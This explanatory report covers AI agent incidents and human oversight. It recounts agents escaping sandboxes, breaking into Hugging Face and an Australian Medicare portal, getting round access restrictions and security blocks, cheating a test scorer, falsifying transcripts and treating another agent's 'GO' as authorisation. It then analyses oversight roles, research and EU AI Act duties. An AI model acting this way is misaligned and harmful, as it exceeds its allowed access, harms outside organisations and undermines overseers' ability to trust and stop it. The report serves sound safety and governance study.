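OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI gave to staff for limited, monitored use. One of its tasks came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a security check blocked it.

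The existing controls checked one action at a time. They blocked forbidden actions and asked the user about sensitive ones, but a series of acceptable steps could still lead to something nobody would have approved. In the refund shop, for example, the agent could make three $100 payments to one customer, each within its limit, and together they would settle a $300 claim that a clerk should have decided.

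The harm was small, but OpenAI could not reverse it. Although the company quickly closed the public posting, other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

OpenAI then paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. That rating may be fair for a disposable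 research machine, but the same command on a company's live server could interrupt its business.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the method of withdrawing an agent's authority and returning it after new tests. But OpenAI does not say when the failures happened or how long the pause lasted, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly its staff noticed the failures.

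### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another, but they found a way around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could cheat it. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

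OpenAI had isolated the agents and was monitoring its network with a security tool. To measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. It also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but these were not running on the tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people nevertheless had several warnings.

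| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In July, the leaders handling the incident still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents under test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, then repaired and rebuilt it |
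| 7 July | The repairs were in place | They resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert arrived | They began an investigation |
| 20 July | Evidence linked their agents to the attack | They informed Hugging Face and blocked the tests |

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed three days later that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was.

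The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. According to the technical report's timeline, they obtained the access they used to read these secrets about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI was already investigating by then but had not yet stopped them.

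OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Responders had correctly traced that day's alert to the agents, so the new rule would probably have required a pause if the alert counted as severe.

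OpenAI now also runs its reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked this after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so they may do less well on a failure that looks different.

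The evidence also conflicts on how far supervisors could trust the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR could not resolve questions about OpenAI's supervision because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the company's safeguards and response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though it is critical of the company. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post from the same day says "should have".

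### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines as part of its training or testing. It consulted a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the portal blocked access to some information, the agent broke in and reached both public and non-public files. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

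The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody at either organisation noticed what it had done. OpenAI found the incident only after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched the records of billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released on 23 November.

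OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and staff saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday 14 September, they began testing whether the reported weakness was real. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email arrived. The email may have looked like another routine tip because it described a security vulnerability.

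The government described the harm as relatively minor. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, though the agent did reach information including aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. But the harm was limited by what the portal contained, and OpenAI would have been just as slow to notice if the portal had held patients' records.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

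OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to report another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

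The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a review of how its agencies handle such incidents and began considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The minister responsible also asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. By late November, the government was expected to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### From the act to the response

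The delays differ enormously.

| Case | From the act until whoever ran the agent noticed | From noticing until the main response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Less than 10 minutes | Still no answer about recovery after 30 hours; full recovery later |
| Long-running model | Not published | Not published |
| Hugging Face | 8 days from the start of the break-in, though the first warning came about six weeks before it | 1 day |
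| Medicare | Up to 54 days | 29 days until OpenAI emailed the government |

PocketOS had the quickest human response, but the agent finished the deletion in nine seconds, before anyone could prevent it. Even a person watching the screen might have seen the command appear and been too late to stop it. A delay on deletion, such as the one Railway later introduced, would have made Crane's 10-minute response fast enough.

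The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, which gave people plenty of time to act. Stopping the tests and keeping them stopped would probably have prevented the break-in. Once OpenAI investigated the alert on 19 July, it took only a day to connect its agents with the attack, but Hugging Face had dealt with the intruders six days earlier.

In the Medicare case, an earlier email could not have undone the access, but it would still have helped, because the weakness in the portal went unreported for 83 days and anyone else who found it in that time could have exploited it. When an agent gets into another organisation's system, the delay that matters to that organisation lasts until somebody tells it, even if the agent's owner knew much earlier.

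### Permission, monitoring and response

To prevent a repeat, a company has to know which part of its supervision failed, because the remedies differ. The PocketOS deletion was mainly a permissions failure. The agent could use a credential that allowed it to delete live data, and Railway's system did not make it wait. Closer monitoring would have changed little, but a credential limited to its original purpose would have stopped the deletion even if the agent had ignored every written rule.

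The long-running model had stricter permissions, but it found ways around them, and monitoring that checked one action at a time missed what it was doing. OpenAI's response was the strongest part. It withdrew access, changed the safeguards and tested them before restoring access.

The Medicare breach went undetected for nearly two months. Once OpenAI knew about it, the company spent four weeks establishing more facts, then sent its warning to a general inbox. The agency that received the warning was slow to pass it upwards. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay in detecting the breach, but not the delays in responding to it.

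All three parts failed before the Hugging Face attack, but the failed response seems to have mattered most. Monitoring had already produced an alert, and a person had looked into it. The on-call staff may have struggled to see the behaviour as alarming because the agents were taking a test that required them to attack software. Different people also had different pieces of the evidence. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had traced suspicious network activity to it in June. The leaders dealing with the damaged service in July did not know the board existed, and they repaired the service without realising that the agents had learned to cooperate through it.

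Evidence in a refund shop could be split up in the same way. A clerk sees several odd refunds, the IT department sees the agent opening files it doesn't normally use, and the bank queries a payment. Each has an innocent explanation, so nobody has a reason to stop the agent unless all three reports reach the accountable owner.

### What carries over to ordinary workplaces

The PocketOS case applies directly to other companies because it happened at an ordinary small business during routine work. Any company can check what its agents' credentials allow and make deletions reversible for a day or two. Most of what is known about the case comes from the founder, but Railway's account agrees on the essentials.

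The Hugging Face attack took place under conditions that few workplaces would reproduce. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, turned off safeguards and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained to be persistent. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

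OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the conditions made a large difference. When the company repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a risk at large scale. In a hypothetical case where misbehavior fell from one run in 10 to one in 1,000, a company with 5,000 runs a day would still have about five incidents daily.

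The agents' reaction to impossible tasks is more likely to carry over to office work. An office agent will sometimes get a job it can't do because a file is missing or another system is down. If its instructions count only a finished job as success, it may look for a workaround, as the agent in the Medicare case did when the portal blocked its request for data. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. A company can support this by counting a clear "I could not do this" as an acceptable result when it measures an agent's work.

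Companies that run several agents together should also watch for agents taking permission from one another. During the attack, one agent held back because it had reasoned that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval gate is therefore only useful if approval comes through a channel that other agents can't write to. The falsified transcripts are a reason to prevent agents from editing logs as well.

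These four cases were chosen because they became public, so they cannot show how often agents fail at work. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That makes it hard to dismiss the four as isolated accidents, but there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The organisational lessons depend less on frequency, because any company can have a security alert that nobody has authority to act on, or an inbox for outside warnings that staff read once a day.

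### Taking autonomy back

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in August and September 2026, contrary to the usual story that people give agents steadily more freedom. OpenAI had begun pulling back in July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked away the models, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it.

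In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work during the pause. The training was a concern partly because OpenAI had found that agents sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their training environment, which can teach a model to do so again. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the models' behaviour. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

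The terms for resuming were much stricter than in early July, when the tests restarted two days after responders had found the damage. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work, and requires a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review before that work can resume. Lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically when others did. In July, staff had repaired the service that the agents had damaged, but in August the company also wanted evidence about how the models behaved before it let the largest run proceed.

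OpenAI reported that such a pause caused significant costs and delays to its research, and most companies would feel similar pressure to restart an agent that was doing much of their work. A refund shop can reduce that pressure by deciding in advance who may restart the agent and what evidence that person needs.

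## Which human oversight roles remain meaningful

When a security alert reached OpenAI's responders on 27 June, they could have stopped the tests but let them continue. Putting a person in an oversight role therefore guarantees little, and a company needs a way to tell whether that person can still change what happens.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive such a test, with four conditions, from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. First, the overseer must have the power to change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", but halting a whole production line is a real option, even if an unattractive one. Second, she must have access to enough of the relevant facts to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Third,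 she must be able to decide on an action and carry it out, which people can't do when they are exhausted or when the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Fourth, her intentions must fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce risks and gives proper weight to the people affected.

The refund clerk could fail on any of these. She might refuse a refund after the software has paid it. She might see the agent's summary but not the customer's photograph. She might be tired after hundreds of requests that day, or the shop might pay her a bonus for clearing the queue. Strength in one respect doesn't make up for failure in another, since even a well-informed and alert clerk can't stop a refund if her refusals have no effect.

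Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, based on reasoning and earlier research, not new tests. One of these factors, accountability, can do both. An overseer who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report each time she overrules the system, she may let a doubtful output pass.

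Time pressure is also on the list. Agents act so quickly that it deserves a condition of its own:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

If the refund manager checks her chart every 10 minutes, then needs 5 minutes to work out what has gone wrong and 1 minute to pause the agent, she may take up to 16 minutes to respond to an error. If the shop holds each payment for an hour before sending it, she can stop a wrong one with at least 44 minutes to spare. She could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, however skilled she was, because it took nine seconds.

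The shop can meet the condition by speeding up her response or by delaying the harm. Delaying the harm is usually easier, because a hold on payments is a setting, while the time a person needs to understand a problem is hard to reduce. The hold also has to cover her absences. If she leaves at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m., a fault may go unnoticed for 15 hours, so a one-hour hold is too short overnight. Average response times can also mislead. If a manager averages 16 minutes but takes half an hour for one response in five, a 20-minute hold will expire before those slower responses.

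The condition applies to each harm separately. If the agent sends a wrong refund every 24 minutes and the refunds are not held, an overseer who responds in 16 minutes is too late to stop the first one but can prevent the rest. An overseer who is too slow to stop a single irreversible act can still limit the harm from a repeated fault.

### Seven oversight roles

Companies divide oversight differently, but most of the work falls into seven roles. In a small firm, one person may hold several.

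| Role | What the person does | What would show that the role works | When it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter | States the outcome and the agent's limits | Share of finished work that serves the original purpose, on independent review | The agent writes the plan and she accepts it unread |
| Approver of irreversible actions | Allows or refuses each one | Share of planted errors caught; share of refusals that were right | The action goes ahead whether or not she answers |
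| Handler of exceptions | Decides the cases the agent escalates | Share of decisions that survive a second review; waiting time | She has no time to open the file, or can only confirm the agent's suggestion |
| Live monitor | Watches agents at work and intervenes | Share of staged faults noticed; time to notice | The harm is complete before she can react |
| After-the-fact auditor | Checks finished work and logs | Share of planted errors found; time from finding to correction | Nobody has to act on her findings |
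| Holder of the power to stop | Halts the agent | Time to stop in unannounced drills | She must ask permission, or other agents carry on |
| Accountable owner | Answers for the agent and organises the other roles | Time from a bad result to a change in the agent or its supervision | She cannot change the agent's limits or pay for reviewers |

#### Before the agent acts

The goal-setter is under the least time pressure because she does her work before the agent starts. She needs to know the work well, have the authority to change the goal, and learn the results. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's settings as oversight, but not engineering decisions in general. By that definition, a manager who writes the refund agent's instructions once and never looks at the results has designed its work without overseeing it.

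An approval gate also satisfies the time condition, provided the action waits for approval. Approvers are more likely to lack facts or attention. They need the original evidence, few enough requests to read each one properly, and no penalty for refusing. Reserving the gate for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests but doesn't guarantee attention. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session.

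An approver's override rate, the share of the system's proposals that they reject, tells a company little about how well they oversee the system. Much of the research reviewed in Green (2021), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight.

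Two clerks can have the same override rate and very different effects. Suppose each receives 1,000 refund requests, 50 of them wrong, and refuses 50, an override rate of 5%. The first clerk refuses 40 of the wrong requests and 10 valid ones, so she prevents 40 errors and creates 10. The second refuses at random, so she prevents two or three errors and creates 47 or 48. A rate near zero for months is a reason to check whether anybody is reading the requests, but finding out whether a clerk is doing any good requires both reviewing her refusals and planting errors among the requests.

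#### While the agent works

A person who handles exceptions needs the original documents, the authority to overrule the agent's suggestion and a queue short enough to leave time to use both. They also depend on the agent to send them the right cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a way of selecting these cases called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set.

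A refund would go through without review if the set contained only "pay", but the case would go to the clerk if the set contained both "pay" and "refuse". This method gives escalation a firmer basis than an agent's stated confidence, but at a setting of 95%, up to one set in 20 may leave out the right answer. If that set has one answer, nobody sees the case, and if it has several, the clerk cannot choose the right one unless the shop lets her go outside the set. Restricting her to the set may improve the average decision, but it reduces her power to correct the system.

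A person monitoring an agent live needs a display that shows trouble as it develops, a way to pause the agent, and enough variety to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues accept that even a reflex can be effective oversight, such as hitting the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure a worker. That works because the danger is visible and the right response is obvious, which is rarely true of a wrong entry in a company's accounts.

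Live monitoring is therefore the role most likely to become nominal as agents get faster. A company can preserve part of it with an automatic monitor that pauses the agent before a person steps in, like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model. The person then no longer has to notice and understand the problem in time to stop the agent, and if she is slow, the work is only delayed. This still fails when the automatic monitor doesn't recognise the problem.

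The person with the power to stop an agent may not be watching it. That person needs a control that reaches every copy of the agent and any agents it has started, someone to alert them at night, and advance permission to use the control. They must also know what work stopping could leave unfinished. If the refund agent halts after sending money but before recording the payment, another agent may pay the same customer again. A drill should measure the time from the first alert to the last action by any agent, then check for half-finished work. If the drill takes 25 minutes and the shop holds payments for 20, the stop will come too late to protect payments already on hold.

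#### After the agent has acted

An auditor works too late to stop a payment that has already gone out, but some harms can still be reversed for days. If she finds a wrongly refused claim within the week, the shop can still pay it. For other errors, her findings protect only later cases. She needs logs that agents cannot edit, a sample large enough for the kind of error she is looking for, and someone who is obliged to respond. She should not report to the person whose agent she is checking. If she finds the same fault three months in a row, she is doing her job well, but the company is not acting on her findings.

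The accountable owner needs authority over the agent's permissions, money for reviewers and reports from the people in the other roles in the table. She can fix those roles when they stop working, for instance by lengthening a hold or hiring a second clerk. A company can ask her whether she could take the agent out of service this afternoon, and what she changed after the last bad result. If there has been no bad result, the company can rehearse one. Staff should see the owner's name wherever they see the agent's work, because some managers in the Boston University and BCG experiment took less responsibility for drafts by an "AI employee".

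### How overseers experience the work

Fitting intentions are hard to maintain in a job that feels pointless. Grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues suggest what can make oversight feel that way. The 12 participants had all graded student work before, and the researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the AI's marks. Participants met in groups of three for two two-hour sessions. In the first, each group checked the AI's marks and discussed the experience. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

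One participant blamed the urge to regrade the tests on the layout, which resembled an ordinary exam and brought back old grading habits. Two groups therefore removed the choice to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. This design suits a reviewer looking for a few errors among many answers, but it could leave a less informative record unless the software logs which answers the reviewer opened.

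Participants' feelings about the work depended partly on which errors they looked for. One focused on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group tried to keep students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. But looking only for unfair failures leaves overgenerous marks unchecked. Similarly, a refund clerk who looked only for customers the agent had wrongly turned away might enjoy her work but miss every overpayment.

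Faas and colleagues combined these results with a model of job design to produce 12 considerations for interfaces. These include varied cases, feedback on the effect of a correction and freedom to choose what to check first. Some participants' wishes might weaken oversight. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. The researchers caution that making the AI more companionable may affect how well people oversee it.

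### Different meanings of "human control"

People who want human control over agents may have different roles in mind. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two new Reddit communities. One discussed OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machine, and the other discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mainly observe. The data contain 865 posts and 1,868 comments, which the researchers grouped into 698 threads, and run to 6 February 2026, about a week after both communities became active.

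A statistical model sorted the threads into three topics according to the words that tended to occur together. One analyst then gave each topic a theme.

| Theme | OpenClaw community | Moltbook community |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 55% | 20% |
| Delegating and using tasks | 35% | 1% |
| Reliability and risks in execution | 11% | 79% |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the OpenClaw and Moltbook communities both cared about human control but understood it differently. To OpenClaw users it meant permissions, limits and ways to repair mistakes, while in the Moltbook community it concerned trust, identity and who was responsible for what an agent posted.

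The percentages support this conclusion less well than they seem to. None of the three topics has "control", "approval" or "permission" among its ten most typical words. The typical words of the topic closest to Moltbook include "agent", "human", "post" and "think", which have little obvious connection with reliability. The statistics show convincingly that the two communities talked about different things, and a second method of grouping the threads gave a similar result. Conclusions about what each community meant by control depend much more on the analyst's interpretation. A week of discussion among early enthusiasts is also a poor guide to what employees want.

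The distinction is still useful because a customer can't tell from the refund agent's spending limit whether a person wrote the reply she received, and labeling the agent doesn't prevent a wrong payment. A company that promises "human control" in a policy should say which role it means and who holds it.

### Responsibility without power

A nominal role can be worse than no role if the person in it takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish uses the term for cases where people are held responsible for what an automated system did even though, in her view, they had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the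 technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, and this can happen by accident or by design.

The refund clerk would be in this position if she approved 500 requests a day from short summaries and then lost her job over a $900 fraud. The record would show her name beside the payment, but not that the shop had given her less than a minute for each request or that the agent had left the suspicious invoice out of its summary.

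The four conditions help separate fair blame from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires the first three: power, knowledge and self-control. A clerk who lacks any of these is not responsible for the outcome, even if her job description assigns it to her. If she had the invoice, the time and the authority to refuse, but approved the payment because she didn't care, she bears some responsibility even though an agent proposed it. Others can share responsibility, including the manager who set her workload. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from this moral one.

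This answers the worry that the crumple zone idea could excuse every operator, but it does not address Elish's practical concern. Investigators often see a person's last click more easily than the decisions that made a mistake likely. A company can reduce this risk by recording what the approver saw, how long she had and how many requests she had already handled. It should also decide, before anything goes wrong, what the owner, the vendor and the approver are each responsible for.

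### Green's criticism of oversight laws

Green argues that some laws make this problem worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including legislation, official guidance and material on two disputed American risk-assessment tools. The policies took three approaches, and he finds fault with each.

Some oversight policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others require a person to keep discretion over the decision, although people tend to override algorithms badly. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They usually expect the person to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. In the experiments Green reviews, explanations didn't help people use algorithms better and sometimes increased their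 trust in wrong recommendations.

His second objection is that such policies make faulty systems seem safe and shift blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. The chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

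He would require an agency to show in writing, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A private company has no equivalent of this public review, but it could still require evidence. Before giving an AI agent access to payments, for example, it could test whether its clerks catch planted errors.

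Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Operators in some studies have caught automated errors, and researchers are learning which designs help them. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues warn against discarding human oversight, and warn lawmakers against relying on it, before anyone has defined what makes it effective.

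The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests, because Green wants evidence before anybody relies on human oversight, and the four conditions specify what that evidence should cover. But Sterz and colleagues did not measure whether any overseers meet those conditions. Their reply also doesn't address Green's point that perfect checking could make an unjust system look respectable. If a company should not be using an agent to monitor its staff at all, having a clerk correct the agent's mistakes does not help, and only the goal-setter or the owner can decide against using it.

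Green defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His findings therefore apply most directly to people who approve decisions or handle exceptions, whereas his remedy relies on people who set goals, demand evidence and answer for the system. Most of the research concerned algorithms that advised a person, so it cannot show how well people supervise agents that act on their own.

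### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* of the Act, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act divides this work between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build suitable measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

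Article 14 lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match these with their own conditions. The examples here concern an agent that ranks job applicants and sends rejections.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Access to facts | The recruiter notices that the agent has begun rejecting everyone with a career break |
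| Remain aware of automation bias | Access to facts and capacity to act | She knows that a high ranking may sway her |
| Interpret the output correctly | Access to facts | She knows what a score of 80 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Power and capacity to act | She interviews an applicant whom the agent ranked low |
| Intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | Power and capacity to act | She stops the agent before it sends the remaining rejections |

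Sterz and colleagues point out that the list does not mention understanding the system's inputs and includes little about the overseer's intentions. It also sets no time limit for stopping a system, so a stop button that takes effect only after the last rejection has been sent could pass a superficial inspection. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training, so awareness of it is a modest safeguard.

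Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Other high-risk agents could in principle work under supervised autonomy if people can oversee them effectively. A separate European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company that lets an agent reject applicants without human involvement needs to consider that law as well as the AI Act.

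The deployer's duties are in Article 26. As the article stood in May 2026, before that summer's amendments, the European Commission's *Article 26* required a deployer to do the following:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk even when used as instructed.
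- Report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.
- Tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, in the listed high-risk uses.

The requirement for authority and support is the Act's best protection against moral crumple zones, because an employer cannot meet it just by making somebody responsible. It is also easy to neglect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can name an overseer without showing that she has the training, the time or permission to stop anything. Neither article requires a single accountable owner,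 so appointing one is the company's choice.

Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the hiring agent, a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists. In an experiment, testers could insert faulty rankings, count how many the recruiter catches and time how long she takes to halt the rejections. The experiment would give far better evidence, but a small employer may not be able to afford it. Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more precise, but Sterz and colleagues warn that courts might still find that a system built to them lacks effective oversight.

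#### When the duties start and which agents they cover

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems with the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety legislation already covers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these dates as a fixed timeline, so companies can plan for them.

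Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on whether it is an agent. The listed uses fall in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, biometrics and law enforcement, but not every system in those areas is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is a likely candidate. IAPP says that routing insurance claims also needs a more careful assessment than a chatbot that answers employees' general questions. It advises companies to keep an approved note explaining why each system is or isn't high-risk.

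Most of the agents described so far would probably fall outside these rules. Refunding headphones, fixing code and matching invoices are not obviously high-risk uses, even though an agent doing them can cause a company to lose its database or a great deal of money. But the same software can become high-risk when its job changes. For example, an agent that schedules interviews may need little legal review until a manager asks it to decide whom to interview.

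### Grading and paying people who manage agents

Many companies base a manager's grade and pay partly on how many people report to her. The *Financial Times* column in The Irish Times, which drew on interviews with human resources executives and specialists, reported that some organisations were already discussing what happens when agents replace some of those people. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at Altana, a supply-chain technology company with nearly 300 employees, said that companies would have to rethink pay. She said one could argue that if everybody manages agents, everybody has management responsibilities and should earn accordingly.

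Nobody in the column described a finished pay scheme, but the interviewees agreed that a manager who halved her human team and took on several dozen agents would not have her pay cut, partly because she would have saved the company money. There are also signs of a market for specialists. The hiring-data company Draup counted almost 660% more advertisements for banking jobs involving "responsible AI" than a year earlier, although the column gives no starting number and such jobs may have little to do with managing agents. These interviews and advertisements show that companies are considering the question, but not how most of them will answer it.

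The number of agents a manager runs would be a poor replacement for headcount in setting her pay. She can start 30 agents in an afternoon, and paying her for each one would encourage her to run more than she can supervise. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive who advises on the future of work, said he had learnt to run no more than two or three at once. A better basis for grading the job would be the harm a bad decision could do, the knowledge needed to recognise one and the hours on call.

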